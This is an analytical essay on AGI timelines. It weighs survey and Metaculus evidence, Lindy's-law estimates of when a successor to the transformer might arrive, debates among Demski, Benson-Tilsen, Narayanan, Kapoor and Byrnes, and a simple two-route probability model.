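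In a March 2026 talk, OpenAI's Sam Altman bet that "there is another new architecture to find" that would bring as big a gain as the transformer did over the LSTM. In January 2025 he had claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the bet as an admission that AGI requires such a breakthrough, but Altman does not say that in the words Marcus quotes. Another gain as large as the roughly 350-fold one that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer would make AGI far cheaper to build, whether or not it was necessary. Altman also recommended using AI to look for the new architecture, which fits the idea that current models can help invent their successors.

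### A survey and a forecast that seem to disagree

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 experienced researchers that included a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The article also lists weaknesses the panel saw in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning.

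About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Respondents could choose their topics, so the number who answered the question about AGI may be well below 475. For example, AAAI (2025) reports that only 31 percent answered the questions on embodied AI, and warns that this group was self-selected. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, so the answers may not reflect what researchers think of the methods of late 2026.

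Forecasters on Metaculus seem to believe the opposite. Their median forecast on Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* was 95 percent in about October 2024, with 267 people taking part. The mean was 84.8 percent because some gave much lower probabilities.

The two results are compatible because the questions use different definitions. AAAI asked whether scaling up current approaches would be enough, while Metaculus asked about deep learning in general, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The figures also measure different things, since 76 percent is a share of people and 95 percent is a probability. Suppose someone believes that AGI will arrive and assigns these invented probabilities:

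| How the first AGI will be built | Probability |
|---|---|
| by scaling up current approaches | 15% |
| by deep learning with important new ingredients | 80% |
| by something other than deep learning | 5% |

This person would join the 76 percent in the AAAI survey and would also answer 95 percent on Metaculus.

However, different definitions may not explain the whole gap. The Decoder also reports that 60 percent of the AAAI respondents thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic. A half-symbolic system might still count as "based on deep learning" if a trained network handled most of the task, but someone who expects symbols to play so large a part should probably put the chance of meeting that description below 95 percent. The researchers and the forecasters therefore probably disagree to some extent.

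## If a new method is needed, how soon could it arrive, and with what effect?

The need for a new method would make AGI distant only if that method took a long time to find or develop, though people who think current methods are not enough often conclude that AGI must be far away. Nobody can estimate the wait by studying the missing method, since nobody has yet invented or recognised it. Scott Alexander tried to estimate it from the ages of existing methods, in the same Astral Codex Ten essay as his evolutionary tree of AI.

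### Alexander's estimate

Alexander again uses Lindy's law, this time with the age of a method instead of a trend. Under this law, a method that has led for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of still leading after t more. The formula assumes that we are observing the method at a random point in its time in the lead, so any fraction of that time is equally likely to have passed. Lasting at least t more years means that the first T years are at most T/(T + t) of the total, and the chance of that is T/(T + t). The median wait for a successor is therefore T years, and there is a 25 percent chance of one within T/3 years.

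*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the rule with a geyser whose sign says it last erupted 100,000 years ago. A passer-by who knows nothing else should put the chance of an eruption in the next year at about one in 100,000.

Alexander dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010. Counting from 2026, the median wait for something as revolutionary as the transformer is nine years, with a 25 percent chance of it arriving within three. For something as revolutionary as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance within about five. Even people who are sure that LLMs will fail should therefore take seriously the possibility of a replacement within three to five years. Alexander notes that many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take about that long.

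The rule also allows very long waits. It gives a 10 percent chance that the transformer will still lead in 81 years, and its middle 90 percent interval for the wait runs from about six months to 171 years. Alexander stresses the short waits because he is arguing against people who treat the need for a new method as a reason to relax, but someone arguing the opposite could cite the long ones.

### Which method are we counting from?

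Alexander uses two starting dates, but one could also reasonably count from the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation or from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

| Method in the lead | Since | Median wait for a successor | 25% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs trained to reason | 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 83% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 53% |
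| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | about 5 years | 38% |
| Networks trained by backpropagation | 1986 | 40 years | about 13 years | 20% |

All four rows describe the same systems, since a 2026 reasoning model is usually a transformer trained by backpropagation. The median wait ranges from 2 to 40 years because each row concerns replacing a different part. Another stage of training might be enough to end the reign in the first row, while the reign in the last would end only if AI systems stopped learning by backpropagation. A critic therefore has to name the faulty part before using the rule to estimate a date. LeCun objects to learning mainly from text, which researchers could change without giving up backpropagation, so the 40-year row is a poor guide to how long his alternative will take.

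We also cannot use the rule to predict whether the next big method will be the one needed for AGI. For instance, an invention as important as the transformer might greatly reduce the computation needed to process video without making AI systems any better at learning on the job.

Lindy's law also assumes that the longer the current method has dominated, the longer the expected wait for the next one. Discoveries might instead arrive at random at a steady average rate, in which case the time since the last one wouldn't matter. If the average is one every nine years, the chance of a discovery within three years is 28 percent, close to the 25 percent under Lindy's law. But the chance of waiting more than 30 years is only 4 percent, compared with 23 percent. The choice of rule therefore affects Alexander's short-term estimate less than the long-term one.

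### From invention to use

Alexander's numbers are for when a new method arrives, and developers would still have to turn it into a useful system. He notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but says developers spent most of that time scaling up. If someone invents a better method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train it with enough compute for a network the size of a human brain.

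History gives this argument some support. Researchers had backpropagation in 1986, but AlexNet didn't come until 2012, partly because they lacked large datasets and fast chips. Both were plentiful by the time the first papers on written reasoning appeared, and reasoning models followed only about two years later.

Compute is not the only cause of delay. Laboratories have spent years building software and datasets for transformers, and a different method may not be able to use them. Even the modest change to hybrid models caused Ai2 problems with its software and post-training. A method that does not consist mainly of large, regular multiplications might also run badly on existing GPUs, in which case the laboratories' large stock of chips would help much less. In a May 2025 press report excerpted by Slashdot, the writer accepted that the new idea could arrive tomorrow but thought the industry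 would still need years to develop it.

Systems that act in the world also need testing there. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, Ajeya Cotra summarises his argument that this limits how fast AI can progress. The two discuss how developers of products such as self-driving cars must wait for the product to fail in real use before it can learn from those failures, and how people may not want to be test subjects. This limit applies much less to an AI that writes programs inside a laboratory, where a failed attempt has minor consequences.

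Developers may also take time to notice that a method is important. Some improvements look small, or even harmful, until they are used at large scale. The method that eventually replaces the transformer may therefore already be in a published paper that few people have read, in which case the only remaining delay is the time until someone scales it up.

### More researchers, and AI researchers

New ideas may become harder to find as a field matures, because people find the easy ones first. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers as they mature, and that the two effects usually cancel out, leaving the time between advances about constant. He adds that the number of AI researchers is growing at a rate unprecedented in science, and that AI systems will soon contribute to the research. He therefore treats the Lindy's law estimate as an upper limit on the wait for a new method.

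Suppose, for illustration, that research effort doubles every three years and every hour of work is equally likely to produce the transformer's successor. We can then apply the rule to hours of work instead of years. Researchers would do as much work in the next 2.7 years as they have done since 2017, so the median wait would fall from nine years to 2.7. The 25 percent point would fall from three years to just over one.

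This example leaves out the fact that ideas are getting harder to find, and it counts an hour spent tuning an LLM the same as an hour spent looking for its replacement. Alexander himself thinks leading laboratories won't risk pursuing replacements while scaling still works. If scaling stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have.

Commenters at Astral Codex Ten disagreed about this. One thought the companies must already be trying every approach because they are competing with one another. Another argued that the business case for continual learning, for example, is weak. A company that replaces its main model every few months gains little from a model that slowly learns on the job, and a customer whose copy had learned for a year would have to start again with each new release. If that is right, laboratories may be neglecting continual learning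 mostly for commercial reasons, and could make faster progress if they had a reason to try.

### Are laboratories ready to change methods?

Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who both work on AI alignment, argued about this in 2025. At the time, Demski put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 60 percent. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he explains that the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, made him more confident because it showed that the leading laboratories were willing to innovate when returns from one method diminished.

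Demski counts two such changes of direction, and thinks each raised the limit on what a model could learn. A model that only predicts text can at best match what people write in large quantities. Human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as a good answer, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems raises it to whatever a computer can check, which can be well beyond human ability. Because both changes had come within four years, he expected more in the next four.

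Benson-Tilsen thinks these changes are of the wrong kind. In his view, general intelligence probably requires several deep ideas about how to learn and think, and we have no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. Most researchers never have such an idea, and the lucky ones have one in a lifetime. As far as he knows, OpenAI and its competitors are not working on such ideas. If so, automating routine research would help little, because the laboratories would only do the wrong work faster. He put the chance that their current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4 percent.

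He also doubts that LLMs can learn to make discoveries by reading about them. Scientists rarely write down their false starts and half-formed combinations of ideas, so their writing contains the results of discovery but leaves out most of the process. Reasoning training partly addresses this, because a model makes its own attempts, including false starts, and learns which ones lead to correct answers. But it works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, and there is no known answer to check a new theory of learning against.

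Demski replied that AI research may not need ideas of that size. A programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm ten times faster by finding a few things to improve, and AI researchers can test an idea by running it. If it fails, they can try another, as many times as they need. He also thinks LLMs could speed up the search for better methods even if they keep some basic weaknesses.

The o1 model supports a narrower conclusion than the one Demski draws from it. OpenAI kept the pretrained network and added a stage of training, which probably increased the training compute by less than a fifth. This shows that a laboratory will change its training recipe when the change is cheap and builds on what it has. Giving up the pretrained network would mean losing far more money and experience, and no leading laboratory has yet faced that choice. Benson-Tilsen's claim about rare ideas is also hard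 to test, because he bases it on the history of ideas and there is no agreed way to decide whether reasoning training was a deep idea or a useful trick.

Demski once put the chance that deep learning was the right paradigm for AGI at about 50 percent. Benson-Tilsen objected that the question of the right "paradigm" is too vague to support many conclusions. AGI will be a computer program, but people can know this without knowing how to write it. Similarly, even if every component of the first AGI uses deep learning, researchers could still be missing most of the design. Correctly predicting that AGI will belong to the deep learning family therefore does little to narrow down when it will arrive.

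### The ladder of generality

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe progress in AI methods as climbing a "ladder of generality". Each new rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. Early machines had to be rebuilt for each task, but programmable computers needed only new instructions. Machine learning replaced many of the instructions with examples, and pretrained models greatly reduced the number of examples needed. Now a user can often just describe the task.

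Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can say when the next rung will come. From any one rung, it is hard to tell whether the leading method can become more general or is a dead end, and nobody knows how many rungs are left. A forecast extrapolated from the dates of earlier rungs would depend on which inventions count as rungs, much as Alexander's estimate depends on his landmarks.

This contradicts Alexander less than it seems to. If nobody can predict when the next rung will be reached, nobody can be confident that it is decades away. Spreading probability between six months and 171 years is one way to express that ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to putting any number on it, but anyone who has to plan for the next ten years uses some probability, even if only implicitly.

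They disagree with Alexander more clearly about what happens after the invention. They argue that a new method affects the world only after people have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, describes this process as slow and full of friction, and says that buying more chips from Nvidia cannot speed it up. Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, doesn't expect even self-improving AI to be an exception.

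These delays matter more for forecasts of jobs and economic growth than for forecasts of what the best AI system can do in a test. Similarly, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls technical capabilities more predictable than AI's effects on society. A laboratory could therefore reach the next rung many years before most people noticed a difference at work, unless the new method also adapted much better to existing jobs.

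### Would progress resume or jump?

Alexander expects a new method to continue progress from where LLMs stop, at about the same rate. In the past, he says, a new method became useful when adding compute to the old one no longer improved results, and it allowed scaling to continue. If this happens again, extending the LLM trend will give roughly the right forecast even if LLMs never reach AGI.

If a new method started where the old one stopped and improved at the same rate, a one-year stall would delay every later milestone in the forecast by a year. But the new method could start well below that level and need years to catch up. It could also improve faster than LLMs did, as the transformer improved faster with compute than the LSTM.

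Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects a much more abrupt change. In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), he argues that LLMs will never become AGI and that a different, more brain-like learning system eventually will. He usually estimates that such a system is 5 to 25 years away. As evidence that it is possible, he points to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in the human genome, so it cannot be enormously complicated, yet people with this same brain design went from hunting and gathering to building computers and rockets.

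Byrnes thinks matching human thought will take very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could both train and run a human-level system, and that training would take a thousand times less compute than the LLMs of 2022 did. The largest of those used a few times 10^24 FLOP, so his guess implies a few times 10^21. Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation over a human childhood was 10^24, hundreds of times more. Estimates of how much useful computation the brain does vary too widely for either figure to rule out the other.

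He also expects the last stage of development to be short. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, and Byrnes thinks the same imitation limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work out almost everything for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do intellectual work that LLMs cannot, its designers would have solved most of the hard problems, and they could then make it bigger, run it faster or copy it. Byrnes guesses that getting from a clearly relevant system to a superintelligent one would take at most 30 person-years of research and at most two years.

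The cortex is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but weaker evidence that people will find it suddenly. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and even a method with a short description can be very hard to discover. One commenter under the essay also questioned whether a brain-like system would stay unimpressive for long. The commenter argued that developers could train an early version on the best human data with about 10^26 FLOP, which would make it useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and make progress more gradual. This seems likely if the method can use imitation at all, because companies would have a strong reason to sell an early version. Another comment gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with few chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

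If LLM progress slowed, Alexander would expect a short pause before the trend resumed. Byrnes, however, thinks the LLM trend is almost no help in predicting when AGI will come, because he believes the important work is happening in small experiments that attract little attention.

### A forecast with two routes

A forecast can allow for both possibilities by adding the chance that present methods succeed to the chance that a new method succeeds in time:

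chance of AGI = p + (1 − p) · q · s

Here p is the chance that present methods reach AGI within the period. If they don't, q is the chance that a new method arrives early enough to mature, and s is the chance that such a method would be enough to reach AGI.

As an illustration, take a period of ten years and suppose p is 20 percent. Suppose also that a new method needs three years to mature, so it has to arrive within seven. Lindy's law, counting from the transformer, gives q = 7/(9 + 7) = 7/16. If such a method is sufficient half the time, the total is

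0.2 + 0.8 × 7/16 × 0.5 = 0.375

or about 37 percent. Nearly half of this comes from the new method. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that present methods suffice (20%) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 61% |
| Age of the method to be replaced (9 years) | 2 years | 51% | 40 years | 26% |
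| Time for a new method to mature (3 years) | 1 year | 40% | 7 years | 30% |
| Chance that the new method suffices (50%) | 10% | 24% | 90% | 52% |

The time to mature matters least over this range, although people often argue about it. Changing several inputs together has a much larger effect. With a 10 percent chance for present methods, a 40-year-old method to replace, seven years to mature and a 25 percent chance of sufficiency, the total falls to 12 percent. With a 50 percent chance for present methods, a two-year-old method to replace, one year to mature and a 90 percent chance of sufficiency, it rises to 87 percent.

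In the example, if present methods are certain to fail (p = 0) and the other inputs stay the same, the chance of AGI within ten years is still 7/16 × 0.5, or about 22 percent. To get below 5 percent, a sceptic would also have to argue that the new method will come late, mature slowly or probably be insufficient. Alexander's essay has the opposite gap, because he moves quickly from the arrival of a new method to the arrival of AGI. If p is zero and the new method needs no time to mature and always suffices, the chance is 10/19, or 53 percent.

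The inputs are not independent. If present methods fail after companies have spent trillions of dollars on them, AGI is probably harder than people thought, and s should be lower. If laboratories look seriously for a replacement only after scaling stalls, a stall in the eighth year leaves too little time, whatever value Lindy's law gives for q. But LLMs that fall short of AGI could still help people find and test the new method, which would raise q and shorten the time the method needs to mature. A forecaster who expects LLMs to be very useful in research should therefore assign the second route a higher probability than one who, like Byrnes, expects them to remain about as useful as a search engine.
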